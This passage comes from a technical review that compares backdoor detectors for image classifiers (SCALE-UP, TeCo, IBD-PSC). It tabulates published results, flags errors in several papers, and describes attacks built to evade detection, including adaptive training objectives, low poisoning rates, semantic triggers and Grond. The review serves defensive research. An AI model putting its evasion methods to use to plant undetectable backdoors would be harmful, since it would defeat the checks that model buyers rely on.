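| 10 | 53% | 100% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 96% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the first three rows, the share of clean images flagged is close to the share of the large class, as it would be if the detector flagged every clean image in that class and no others. This suggests that the false alarms fall mostly on the large class, but Lin and colleagues do not break them down by class. They attribute the decline to a single threshold and other statistics that the large class dominates.

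The last row does not fit this pattern, because the detector flagged almost nothing. Two unrelated detectors in the same comparison also fell to nearly zero there, so the experiment or the trained model may be the cause, rather than SCALE-UP. In the other rows, the large class was also the target class, so we can't tell from these results whether its size or its being the target made its images stable. Either way, a detector that catches every poisoned image but also flags 84% of the clean ones is of little use.

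### Models without a backdoor and simple datasets

A buyer who installs a detector usually doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. If it has none, every alarm is false. Hou and colleagues trained five clean models on each of their three image collections. IBD-PSC flagged 2.1% to 3.0% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6.1% to 7.0% on the traffic signs of GTSRB, and 0.3% to 0.4% on the ImageNet subset. Liu and colleagues found a much higher rate for TeCo, about 55%, on a clean traffic-sign classifier.

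The 60% error limit in IBD-PSC's search for layers helps keep false alarms down, because the first altered model then labels less than 40% of the defender's sample of clean images correctly. An image can exceed the threshold of 0.9 only if all five altered models give its original label a probability above 0.5, since four perfect scores cannot make up for a lower one. So if the sample is representative, IBD-PSC cannot flag much more than 40% of clean images overall, though it can flag more within a single class, as it did for WaNet. SCALE-UP uses the same multipliers for every model and has no comparable limit.

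Hou and colleagues attribute IBD-PSC's higher false positive rate on traffic signs to overfitting to clean images, which is also how Guo and colleagues explained SCALE-UP's failures on simple datasets. Hou and colleagues expect real applications to resemble ImageNet more closely, but reading traffic signs with a camera is also a real application.

The figures across datasets are consistent with this explanation. In Pal and colleagues' tests, plain SPC flagged 4% to 7% of clean images on Tiny ImageNet, about 15% on the ImageNet subset and 18% to 19% on CIFAR-10. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean images rose in the same order, from about 53% to 62% to 88%. IBD-PSC's false alarms on clean models also increased from the ImageNet subset to CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, as did the accuracy of Hou and colleagues' backdoored classifiers.

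This pattern does not show that overfitting is the cause, because accurate models are often confident about images they have never seen, and confident predictions are harder to change. Neither team measured overfitting directly. Scoring the training images and new images with the same model would be a simple test. If overfitting makes clean predictions stable, the training images should cause clearly more false alarms.

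For MNIST, clipping is another possible cause. The digits are mostly white strokes on a black background, so multiplication barely changes them apart from thickening their grey edges. Lin and colleagues measured a false positive rate of only 17.5% when the classes were nearly balanced, about the same as Pal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If clipping left predictions unchanged, SCALE-UP would flag nearly all the digits. The rate is lower perhaps because thicker strokes are enough to change many predictions, or because of the choice of threshold. SCALE-UP's difficulties with digits therefore seem to depend at least as much on the mix of classes as on the simplicity of the images.

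## Which known attacks the tests miss

Clipping and class effects explain errors on individual images, but with some attacks a detector gives triggered and clean images similar scores across a whole test set. Hou and colleagues ran SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC on the same backdoored ResNet-18 models, so the detectors' results are directly comparable. They tested thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven of these on the ImageNet subset. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, then on the ImageNet subset where tested.

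| Attack | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.962 / 0.967 | 0.998 / 0.978 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Blend | 0.644 / 0.531 | 0.675 / 0.958 | 0.998 / 0.989 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 / 0.932 | 0.748 / 0.926 | 0.972 / 0.994 |
| Input-aware | 0.967 / 0.322 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.983 / 0.994 |
| WaNet | 0.672 / 0.563 | 0.923 / 0.903 | 0.984 / 0.967 |
| ISSBA | 0.942 / 0.945 | 0.901 / 0.945 | 1.000 / 0.989 |
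| BATT | 0.959 / 0.967 | 0.914 / 0.690 | 0.999 / 0.998 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.943 | 0.818 | 0.980 |
| TaCT | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| SRA | 0.580 | 0.933 | 0.976 |
| BPP | 0.860 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Narcissus | 0.673 | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Average of the entries | 0.825 / 0.747 | 0.899 / 0.904 | 0.985 / 0.990 |

Some averages printed in the paper do not match the individual scores. For the first seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the printed averages are 0.731 for SCALE-UP and 0.858 for TeCo, but the individual scores average 0.874 and 0.867, so the two detectors were about equal on those attacks. TeCo's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from the other six attacks, where it averages 0.936 and SCALE-UP averages 0.769.

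Hou and colleagues count an AUROC below 0.7 as a failure. By that standard, SCALE-UP fails on five of the thirteen CIFAR-10 attacks (Blend, WaNet, TaCT, SRA and Narcissus), TeCo fails only on Blend, and IBD-PSC fails on none. On the ImageNet subset, TeCo narrowly fails on BATT, while SCALE-UP fails on Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack. SCALE-UP detected the input-aware attack easily on CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet subset its AUROC was 0.322, worse than guessing, because triggered images lost their label more readily than clean ones.

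SCALE-UP and TeCo mostly fail on different attacks, so a defender with hard-label access could run both and flag an image if either one does. The combination would miss only one attack in the table, Blend on CIFAR-10. But it would also wrongly flag every clean image that either detector flags, and SCALE-UP alone flags many.

The paper attributes the rivals' failures to hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that every triggered image carries the same trigger. SCALE-UP's results do not fit this explanation well. ISSBA and the input-aware attack both vary the trigger from image to image, and SCALE-UP scores above 0.94 against both on CIFAR-10.

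TaCT may defeat SCALE-UP for the same reason as backdoors with several target labels. Its trigger works only on certain source classes, so the model has to recognise the object before it gives the target label. Amplification that ruins the object could therefore change the prediction even if the trigger stays visible. SRA is harder to explain, but Guo and colleagues' theorem about SCALE-UP assumes that the model trains on poisoned images, and in SRA the complete model never does.

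### Where the published scores disagree

Three teams reported SCALE-UP's scores on CIFAR-10. The table uses Guo and colleagues' results for the version with clean images, because Hou and colleagues also used that version. Pal and colleagues used the plain version and scored training images instead of new ones.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
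| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.970 | 0.969 | |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | |
| TUAP | 0.830 | | 0.813 |
| WaNet | 0.925 | 0.672 | 0.726 |

Guo and colleagues' scores differ from Hou and colleagues' by at most 0.011 on four attacks, but by 0.253 on WaNet. The plain version scored 0.918 on WaNet, so the choice of version matters little. A general fault in either team's detector would probably have affected the scores on the other attacks too, so the cause more likely lies in the WaNet models or the images used to test them.

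The poisoning rate cannot explain the gap. Guo and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training images. Hou and colleagues tried five rates from 2% to 10%, and SCALE-UP scored no higher than 0.766 on WaNet at any of them.

Data augmentation does not fully explain the low scores either. Hou and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, Pal and colleagues trained without augmentation, and both found low scores. The extra random warps in the full WaNet attack are also not a full explanation. Hou and colleagues blame these warps for their low MSPC score, but Pal and colleagues left them out and still measured only 0.726 for plain SCALE-UP.

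Three other differences remain:

- Guo and colleagues introduced their method with ResNet-34, a deeper network than the ResNet-18 behind both low scores.
- They adjusted the training of some models to make them less sensitive to noise, which could have changed how stable the clean images were, the triggered images, or both.
- Their test set included copies of the images with added noise, whereas Hou and colleagues describe no such copies. If the noise made clean images easier to disturb, it would have raised the score.

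Changing one of these at a time would show which matters. Until someone does, about 0.7 is the safer estimate for WaNet on CIFAR-10, because two teams got close to it with different training procedures. The doubt may not apply to other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, Guo and colleagues measured 0.946 and Pal and colleagues 0.991. Hou and colleagues report only 0.563 on their ImageNet subset, but their table lists the same AUROC and F1 for STRIP on that attack, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

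SCALE-UP's score of 0.614 on TaCT also conflicts with an earlier result. Guo and colleagues measured 0.971 on a trigger that worked only on images from one class. If both triggers depended on the source class to the same degree, both should have scored low under the explanation suggested above for TaCT. The two attacks may have differed in how strictly the model learned to ignore the trigger on other classes.

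The published results for TeCo conflict mainly on Blend. Liu and colleagues' lowest score on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18 was 0.868, for ISSBA, so their score for Blend was at least that high. Hou and colleagues measured 0.675 for Blend. A different blended picture or blending strength could explain the gap. TeCo does not fail on blended triggers in general, since Hou and colleagues also measured 0.917 for Blend on traffic signs and 0.958 on the ImageNet subset. On the other attacks that can be compared, TeCo scored at least as high in Hou and colleagues' tests as in its own paper. For BadNets, for example, it scored 0.998 in their tests and 0.911 in its own paper.

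All the IBD-PSC scores in the comparison come from Hou and colleagues, who designed the method. They kept its settings fixed across attacks and ran the competing methods with default settings, which is reasonable. But IBD-PSC still lacks the kind of outside check that exposed SCALE-UP's problem with WaNet.

The choice of threshold cannot explain any of these disagreements, because AUROC does not depend on it, but it does explain some poor F1 scores. SCALE-UP's AUROC on PhysicalBA was 0.969, but its F1 was only 0.715. On Narcissus its F1 was 0, which means it caught no triggered images at the chosen threshold.

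TeCo's F1 was between 0.67 and 0.69 on Blend, PhysicalBA, BATT and Label-Consistent. A detector that flags every image gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the images are triggered, so these scores are poor evidence that TeCo separated triggered images from clean ones at its threshold.

### Low poisoning rates and failed triggers

An attacker might try to avoid detection by poisoning fewer training images. The model would then learn the trigger less thoroughly, and its predictions on triggered images might lose some of their unusual stability. Hou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates as low as 0.5%. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then IBD-PSC's AUROC.

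| Poisoned images | BadNets | WaNet | BATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.5%) | 100% / 0.955 | 3.9% / 0.936 | 96.1% / 0.913 |
| 500 (1%) | 100% / 0.950 | 28.6% / 0.953 | 99.3% / 0.948 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 100% / 0.999 | 96.8% / 0.966 | 99.9% / 0.999 |

IBD-PSC gets somewhat worse when less than 2% of the training images are poisoned, but it still ranks most triggered images above clean ones. With BadNets, 250 poisoned images are enough for the attack to succeed every time, and using so few reduces detection only modestly.

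WaNet largely fails at the two lowest rates. At 0.5%, about 96% of the triggered images from other classes do not receive the target label. Hou and colleagues removed these images before scoring the detectors. This is sensible for a defender, because the attack failed on these images and a detector would otherwise be penalized for accepting images that the model may well have labelled correctly.

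However, removing the failures leaves a small and unusual sample. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, and 3.9% of them is about 350. The model may have misclassified some of those as the target class even without a trigger. The results at 1%, where about 2,600 images remain, are more informative.

On these remaining WaNet images, TeCo scored 1.000 at both rates, while SCALE-UP scored 0.461 and 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. At the 0.5% rate, SCALE-UP caught 44% of the triggered images and flagged 39% of the clean ones, while TeCo caught every triggered image and flagged 16% of the clean ones. At the 1% rate, TeCo flagged 7% of the clean images.

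One of IBD-PSC's results at 0.5% must contain an error. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.936, but also reports that the detector caught 79% of triggered images and flagged 86% of clean ones. A detector with those rates cannot have an AUROC above about 0.82. The decimal point may be misplaced, since a false positive rate of 8.6% would fit. The figures for 1% are consistent. There, the detector caught every triggered image and flagged 13% of clean ones.

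SCALE-UP detected both BATT and BadNets with an AUROC above 0.94 at every poisoning rate from 2% to 10%. Both attacks succeeded almost every time in that range, and Hou and colleagues give no SCALE-UP results for them below 2%. TeCo was weaker on BATT, with an AUROC of 0.803 at 2% and 0.914 at 10%.

On the ImageNet subset, WaNet needs many more poisoned images. Its success rate was 0.4% when the attacker poisoned 2% of the training set, 18% at a rate of 4% and 79% at 6%. IBD-PSC scored at least 0.944 at every rate where the paper gives a result. Lowering the poisoning rate there therefore makes the attack fail before it evades the detector.

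### Claims that newer attacks evade detection

Papers that present new attacks often include a short test against SCALE-UP or IBD-PSC. To support a claim of evasion, such a test needs to report a false positive rate, because a threshold that flags nothing will miss every attack. It also needs to include a known attack that the same set-up catches, to show that the detector was working. Each test below lacks at least one of these, and none reports an AUROC for separating triggered images from clean ones.

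#### Triggers tied to ordinary features

A trigger can escape SCALE-UP if the model's response to it fades as quickly as its response to the object. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes an attack on knowledge distillation, in which a user trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, and the student learns the backdoor from the teacher's answers to clean images. The trigger is weak, meaning that it has almost no effect on a model without the backdoor. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in the teachers, and the backdoor usually passed to the students.

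Wang and Zhao planted this backdoor in three CIFAR-10 models with different architectures and measured average confidence as they amplified the pixels. Confidence fell in much the same way for clean and triggered images. Guo and colleagues found the opposite with BadNets and ISSBA. Wang and Zhao's general explanation is that gentle training ties the backdoor to the features the model uses for clean images, instead of creating a separate response to the trigger. If so, amplification should degrade predictions on clean and triggered images together.

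The similar curves are good evidence against a large average difference, but they do not show how often SCALE-UP would catch a triggered image, since two groups can have the same average confidence and different numbers of stable labels. Wang and Zhao also trained versions that learned the trigger more abruptly, and these barely passed to students. They do not report SCALE-UP's results on these versions. If SCALE-UP caught them, the explanation would be much more convincing.

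The same property makes the backdoor easy to remove. Wang and Zhao repaired the teachers by retraining them with a small set of clean images, and the attack success rate dropped from over 99% to between 6% and 11%, about the level in models that never had a backdoor. The repair also lowered the teachers' clean accuracy from 86–88% to 63–77%, but students trained from the repaired teachers reached 84–86%. A buyer who skips repair because it takes too much computing power, and relies only on a consistency test, would not have this protection.

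#### Triggers that need very little learning

*Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ShadowPrint, an attack that optimises a faint pattern so that all pictures carrying it produce similar features inside a network. The victim's model then has little left to learn, so the attack needs only 5 to 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Its success rate was above 95% in most tests.

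The table shows the share of triggered images each detector caught for each of the six versions of the attack. "Altered" means the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned images, and "correct" means the attacker left them unchanged.

| Labels | What the attacker knows | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Model design and some training data | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered | Some training data | 0.4% | 0% |
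| Altered | Neither | 0.4% | 0% |
| Correct | Model design and some training data | 1.0% | 0% |
| Correct | Some training data | 4.6% | 0% |
| Correct | Neither | 11.7% | 0% |

The paper's text says that all detection rates were below 0.12%. Its table gives the rates on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest is 0.117, so the text should say 12%, which is still low.

Zero detections in all six cases would be surprising for SCALE-UP, which flagged about a fifth of clean CIFAR-10 images in other teams' tests. The predictions for the triggered images may have changed under amplification, but the result would be the same if the threshold equalled the highest possible score, as happened in *IDEA*, or if the code contained an error. Feng and colleagues report neither a threshold nor a false positive rate, and they do not show the detector catching an older attack.

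The IBD-PSC results are easier to believe because they vary. In some of them, IBD-PSC flags a smaller share of triggered images than the 2% to 3% of clean images it flags on a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor, so most of these triggered images must have lost confidence when the defender amplified the parameters. The small number of poisoned images might contribute to the low detection rates, though IBD-PSC still detected BadNets well with 250 poisoned images.

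Much of an attack's effect may come from the trigger itself rather than from poisoned training. Wang and Zhao warn that some optimised triggers can fool a model that has no backdoor. In one earlier attack that they tested, the trigger raised the share of images given the target label by about 85 percentage points in a clean teacher model. A consistency test detects what a model learned from poisoned data, so it may miss a trigger that works without such data. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the hardest attack for SCALE-UP to detect was TUAP, which also uses a pattern designed to fool models. Feng and colleagues could check this explanation by running their triggered images through an unpoisoned model.

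#### Triggers that are part of the scene

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is ordinary content, so there is no added pattern for a detector to isolate. For example, in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 models to label images from a category outside the dataset's ten classes, such as fruit and vegetables, as one of those classes, such as "horse".

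Their experiment used SCALE-UP to decide whether a whole model had a backdoor. They combined the SCALE-UP scores of many images into one score per model. The images came from the test set, the training set or a generator. SCALE-UP never scored the actual backdoor images, so the experiment did not test it as an input filter.

For each dataset they had 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, and they measured success with Youden's J:

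$$J=\text{true positive rate}+\text{true negative rate}-1$$

J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With ordinarily trained models, SCALE-UP's best J was 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which means it classified 20 and 21 of 28 models correctly. Berta and colleagues calculate that a J above about 0.3 is unlikely to arise by chance. But they chose the detection threshold and the way of combining SCALE-UP's scores that worked best on the same 28 models, so the evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be. Their own method, which compares a suspect model with reference models, usually did much better.

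It is unclear whether SCALE-UP would flag the backdoor images themselves. The fruit is both object and trigger, so amplification should destroy both and change the label, and SCALE-UP would then miss the image. But Berta and colleagues found that models often assigned unfamiliar pictures in general to the poisoned class. If an amplified fruit looks unfamiliar, the model may keep classifying it as a horse, and SCALE-UP would flag it.

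*C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests a backdoor whose trigger is a concept the picture already contains, such as water. The attacker changes only the training labels. The classifiers are built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With SCALE-UP applied, the attack still succeeded on 92.2% of the images containing the trigger for CIFAR-10, 92.6% for CIFAR-100 and 83.0% for Tiny ImageNet. The success rates of seven older attacks fell below 4% on all three datasets.

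Hu and colleagues also tested older attacks, which provide the comparison missing from Feng and colleagues' test, but the results are suspiciously good. They report that SCALE-UP cut the success rate of Blend on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 0.9% and that of WaNet from 98.5% to 0.7%, while clean accuracy stayed above 92%. A filter would have to catch about 99% of the triggered images to do this, yet Hou and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 0.644 for Blend and 0.672 for WaNet. The networks differ, which may explain part of the gap. But Hu and colleagues also group SCALE-UP with defences that remove triggers or repair models, though it does neither, so it is unclear whether they tested the detector as Guo and colleagues designed it.

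The CIFAR-10 result is also in doubt because the attack may have used "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target label. The attack's scores without any defence match those the paper gives for the concept "airplane", and other experiments in the paper use "airplane" as the target label. If this experiment did too, most of the pictures with the strongest airplane concept would really show airplanes, so the target label would be correct and a detector should let them through. The results on the other two datasets, where the matching concepts are "back" and "horse", are better evidence that a backdoor triggered by ordinary content can escape detection.

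#### Backdoors built into the network's structure

An attacker can also modify a finished network by adding a component that responds to an exact numerical pattern in the pixels. The pattern in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The model does not learn the trigger from data, so the usual explanations for why predictions stay stable under amplification do not apply.

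Ma and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on 20 images from a single class, first without the trigger and then with it. The two sets of SPC values looked similar in a plot with a threshold of 0.5. Twenty images are too few to rule out a useful difference, because the standard error would be about 11 percentage points if SCALE-UP flagged half of them. Images from other classes might also behave differently.

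Ma and colleagues also measure the attack by how much accuracy falls as they add the trigger to more classes, and do not report how often triggered images receive a chosen target label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 41% when half of the classes carried the trigger. This drop shows that the added component disrupts predictions, but SCALE-UP tests for a trigger that holds the prediction at one fixed label. If SCALE-UP missed this attack, the failure would resemble its known weakness against untargeted attacks more than a new way to hide a targeted one.

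## Whether an attacker can train the behaviour away

An attacker who knows the detector can add an objective to the backdoor's training so that the model's predictions on triggered images no longer show the pattern the detector looks for. SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC each present such an adaptive attack against their own method. All three assume that the attacker controls training, as would a supplier who delivers a finished model.

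To succeed, an adaptive attack must keep the detector's AUROC low while the backdoor still works on most triggered images and the model stays accurate enough on clean ones for a buyer to accept it.

### SCALE-UP and random noise

Guo and colleagues added a third term to the loss that trains the model to give amplified triggered images their true labels. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.971 to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. They do not report the adaptive model's accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown whether evading detection lowers it.

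They reply that the adaptive backdoor is fragile. Random noise with a magnitude below 0.3 sharply reduced its success rate but had little effect on ordinary BadNets, so a defender could disable the adaptive attack by adding noise to incoming images. They suspect that the extra goal limits how well the model generalises from its triggered training images.

Noise also damages clean images, and this test measured only its effect on the attacks. In the earlier experiment on altered test images, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale cut a BadNets model's clean accuracy to 36%. If Guo and colleagues measured noise magnitude the same way, much of the range below 0.3 would make the classifier useless. They do report that noise of 0.05 barely affects the accuracy of their ordinary backdoored models. The reply therefore depends on whether noise that weak also stops the adaptive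 attack, but they give no figure for this.

The attacker could also train the backdoor to survive noise by giving noisy triggered images the target label. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but there are reasons to expect it to work. PhysicalBA already uses similar training to make its trigger survive flips and shrinking. The attacker's two goals are also compatible, since one concerns slightly disturbed images and the other concerns images several times brighter. Pursuing both might still reduce accuracy or attack success, but adding noise is too weak to count as a defence against an attacker who anticipates it.

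### TeCo and the cost of even robustness

Liu and colleagues trained the model to react about as strongly to each corruption of a triggered image as to the same corruption of the original image. They tried three weights for this goal on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. Each cell gives AUROC, clean accuracy and attack success rate, in that order.

| Weight of the added goal | BadNets | Low-frequency | ISSBA |
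|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 / 91.5% / 95.0% | 0.939 / 92.9% / 98.9% | 0.868 / 92.7% / 97.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.675 / 85.5% / 30.0% | 0.867 / 89.6% / 94.8% | 0.591 / 89.8% / 91.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.657 / 79.8% / 37.2% | 0.922 / 88.6% / 95.0% | 0.648 / 89.3% / 91.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.576 / 51.1% / 73.9% | 0.859 / 80.2% / 94.4% | 0.713 / 71.3% / 91.8% |

BadNets mostly stops working at the lightest weight, with only 30% of triggered images still receiving the target label. Its AUROC of 0.675 may therefore be weak evidence of evasion, because if it includes the 70% of images on which the trigger failed, TeCo had nothing to detect in most of the triggered images. The low-frequency attack keeps its success rate but remains fairly easy to detect.

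With ISSBA at the lightest weight, TeCo does little better than guessing, while the attack still succeeds 92% of the time and clean accuracy drops by only 2.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can avoid TeCo "to some degree" but sacrifice attack performance. That fits the BadNets results, but the loss with ISSBA is small enough that many attackers would accept it.

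A heavier weight made ISSBA easier to detect and lowered clean accuracy, so a weight below the lightest one tested might suit the attacker even better. The added goal is also only loosely related to TeCo's score, because it compares two images under the same corruption and doesn't measure the spread across corruptions. An attack aimed at that spread might do better.

TeCo still detected the adaptive ISSBA attack when Liu and colleagues repeated it at the lightest weight on other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.910 on GTSRB and 0.914 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.943 and 0.968 for the ordinary attack. They take this as a sign that the adaptive attack is unstable across datasets. But they tried only one weight on these datasets, and a real attacker would adjust it for each one.

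### IBD-PSC and the moving choice of layers

Hou and colleagues tried two main attack designs on CIFAR-10. The first trains the model to label clean images correctly even after amplification, so that its predictions on them look as stable as those on triggered images. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then clean accuracy. A model without a backdoor labelled 94.4% of clean images correctly.

| Share of the total weight on the added goal | BadNets | WaNet | BATT |
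|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.992 / 77.5% | 0.947 / 90.6% | 0.986 / 85.1% |
| 50% | 0.986 / 85.8% | 0.956 / 89.1% | 0.994 / 84.6% |
| 10% | 0.995 / 88.1% | 0.931 / 87.7% | 0.982 / 84.0% |
| 1% | 0.996 / 89.1% | 0.819 / 87.9% | 0.979 / 83.1% |

AUROC stays above 0.93 except for WaNet at the lightest weight, where it falls to 0.819. The paper reports an attack success rate of 81.3% for that model and between 93.5% and 99.6% for the others. These success rates are suspicious because eleven of the twelve are within 0.006 of the corresponding AUROC. Two different quantities are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so either the AUROCs or the success rates for this design may have been copied by mistake.

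Hou and colleagues attribute the detector's resilience to the way it searches for how many layers to amplify. The search stopped at 10 layers on an ordinary backdoored model. On the adaptive model, predictions on clean images survived that much amplification, so the search continued to 15 layers and reached earlier ones that the attacker's training had not covered.

However, the attacker in this test prepared for a particular set of amplified layers and did not train against the search itself. The search also nearly ran out of layers. It started from 15, so the five altered models amplified 15 to 19 of the network's twenty batch normalisation layers. An attacker who pushed the starting point beyond 16 would leave too few layers for five different models. The published procedure has no rule for this case, though a defender could treat it as a warning sign.

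The choice of attacks may also have helped the detector. In the earlier comparison, it still detected BadNets and WaNet well when it amplified all twenty layers, but it failed on Blend, Adap-Patch and Label-Consistent. Repeating the adaptive test with those three would show whether pushing the search towards the early layers defeats the detector.

The second design lowers the amplified models' confidence in the target label for triggered images to about 0.8, below the detector's threshold of 0.9. Where Hou and colleagues report detection results, AUROC was between 0.874 and 0.999, and accuracy often fell sharply. Clean accuracy was 83.2% for BadNets and 74.5% for BATT at the lightest weight, but 10.1% and 46.3% at the heaviest. WaNet did better at the heaviest weight, with an accuracy of 85.2% and an attack success rate of 89.1%. Its AUROC was 0.887.

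The errors of these models are also easy to notice. The adaptive BadNets model assigned the target label to 99.6% of the clean images it misclassified, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary BadNets model. A buyer who counted errors by predicted class on a labelled test set would notice the skew without a backdoor detector.

Hou and colleagues also trained the amplified models to give triggered images their true labels, the same goal that defeated SCALE-UP, but the model failed to learn the backdoor at all. One possible reason is that an amplified model shares nearly all its parameters with the original, so training one to give the true label interferes with training the other to give the attacker's label. An amplified image, by contrast, is a separate input, which a model can learn to treat differently.

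### The price of evasion

As one way to compare these results, the last column of the table gives the AUROC the detector loses for every ten percentage points the attacker loses in clean accuracy and attack success combined. The TeCo rows use the lightest weight. The IBD-PSC rows use the settings that hurt detection the most, or nearly the most. They measure lost accuracy from the 94.4% of a model without a backdoor, which slightly overstates the attacker's loss.

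| Detector and attack | AUROC, ordinary to adaptive | Accuracy lost | Success lost | AUROC lost per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP, BadNets | 0.971 to 0.467 | no number given | no number given | unknown |
| TeCo, ISSBA | 0.868 to 0.591 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 0.33 |
| TeCo, low-frequency | 0.939 to 0.867 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| TeCo, BadNets | 0.911 to 0.675 | 6.1 | 65.0 | 0.03 |
| IBD-PSC first design, WaNet | 0.984 to 0.819 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 0.07 |
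| IBD-PSC second design, BadNets | 1.000 to 0.877 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 0.05 |
| IBD-PSC second design, WaNet | 0.984 to 0.887 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 0.05 |

Among the attacks whose losses are known, ISSBA against TeCo gives an attacker by far the best trade-off. The adaptive attack on SCALE-UP would be a worse trade-off only if it lost more than 15 points. An attacker has to give up a lot to evade IBD-PSC in every row, but the same is true of evading TeCo with BadNets, and Hou and colleagues did not try ISSBA in their adaptive tests. The apparent advantage of IBD-PSC over TeCo therefore rests largely on ISSBA, which was tested only against TeCo.

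Adding the losses in clean accuracy and attack success is a crude measure. A buyer can check clean accuracy but not attack success, so an attacker may care more about losing a point of accuracy. ISSBA would still rank first if only accuracy were counted.

Researchers who built other detectors report a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found that an adaptive attack could partly evade TRACE, their detector for object-detection models, but only by becoming much less effective. Outside image classification, *SpecGuard* (2026) is more informative because it raises the penalty in steps. AUROC was still 0.920 while the backdoor remained fully effective. As detection approached chance, the backdoor's success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, then zero.

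### An outside test with control of training

A detector's inventors have little reason to search for attacks that defeat it, so tests by other teams are stronger evidence. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC against Grond, an attack whose training keeps the backdoor from concentrating in a few conspicuous parts of the network. They designed Grond to withstand many kinds of defence, not these two in particular. Each table cell lists the AUROC, the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images flagged, in that order.

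| Attack | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.763 / 82% / 33% | 1.000 / 100% / 8% |
| Blend | 0.868 / 99% / 39% | 1.000 / 100% / 1% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.762 / 69% / 19% | 0.873 / 54% / 12% |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | 0.546 / 24% / 18% | 0.570 / 0% / 10% |
| Grond, 1% poisoned | 0.488 / 18% / 18% | 0.063 / 0% / 6% |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoned | 0.403 / 7% / 16% | 0.109 / 0% / 5% |

This is stronger evidence of evasion than most attack papers provide, because the same set-up catches older attacks and the table includes false positive rates. Evading detection also seems to reduce accuracy and attack success only slightly. A ResNet-18 with this backdoor labelled 93.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time.

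An AUROC of 0.063 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so triggered images nearly always lost more confidence than clean ones when the defender amplified the parameters. Reversing the score would give 0.937, but a defender does not know in advance which direction indicates a trigger, and flagging both extremes would raise more false alarms. Reversing the score would not help at the 5% poisoning rate, where AUROC is close to 0.5.

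The results do not show how much of the evasion comes from the special training. The trigger is an adversarial perturbation, as in TUAP, so it may partly work even on a model without a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues could separate the trigger's effect from the training's by testing the detectors on a model trained in the ordinary way with the same trigger.

### Attackers who can only poison the data

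An attacker who can only insert images into a training set cannot add a term to the loss or amplify the model during training. The simplest option is to poison fewer images. Guo and colleagues tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates as low as 0.4%, where the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 for triggered images that received the target label, and above 0.8 when the test also included triggered images that did not.

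A low poisoning rate is more dangerous when combined with a different trigger. *IU* (2026) presents an attack with several target labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.39%, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.46 and IBD-PSC's was 0.75. IBD-PSC's F1 was 0.05, so it missed nearly everything at its usual threshold. Both detectors are known to be weak against attacks with several target labels, and that may matter more here than the number of poisoned images.

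Attackers can also weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. They may add triggered images with correct labels to the training data, or train with only part of the trigger and use the full trigger in the attack. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested TeCo against such methods with ResNet-20, setting thresholds to flag about 5% of clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, attack success rate and TeCo's F1, in that order.

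| Poisoned data | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 86.4% / 99.8% / 0.291 | 92.9% / 100% / 0.577 |
| With correctly labelled triggered images | 80.2% / 100% / 0.479 | 94.9% / 100% / 0.151 |
| With partial triggers | 83.0% / 100% / 0.019 | 96.2% / 100% / 0.518 |
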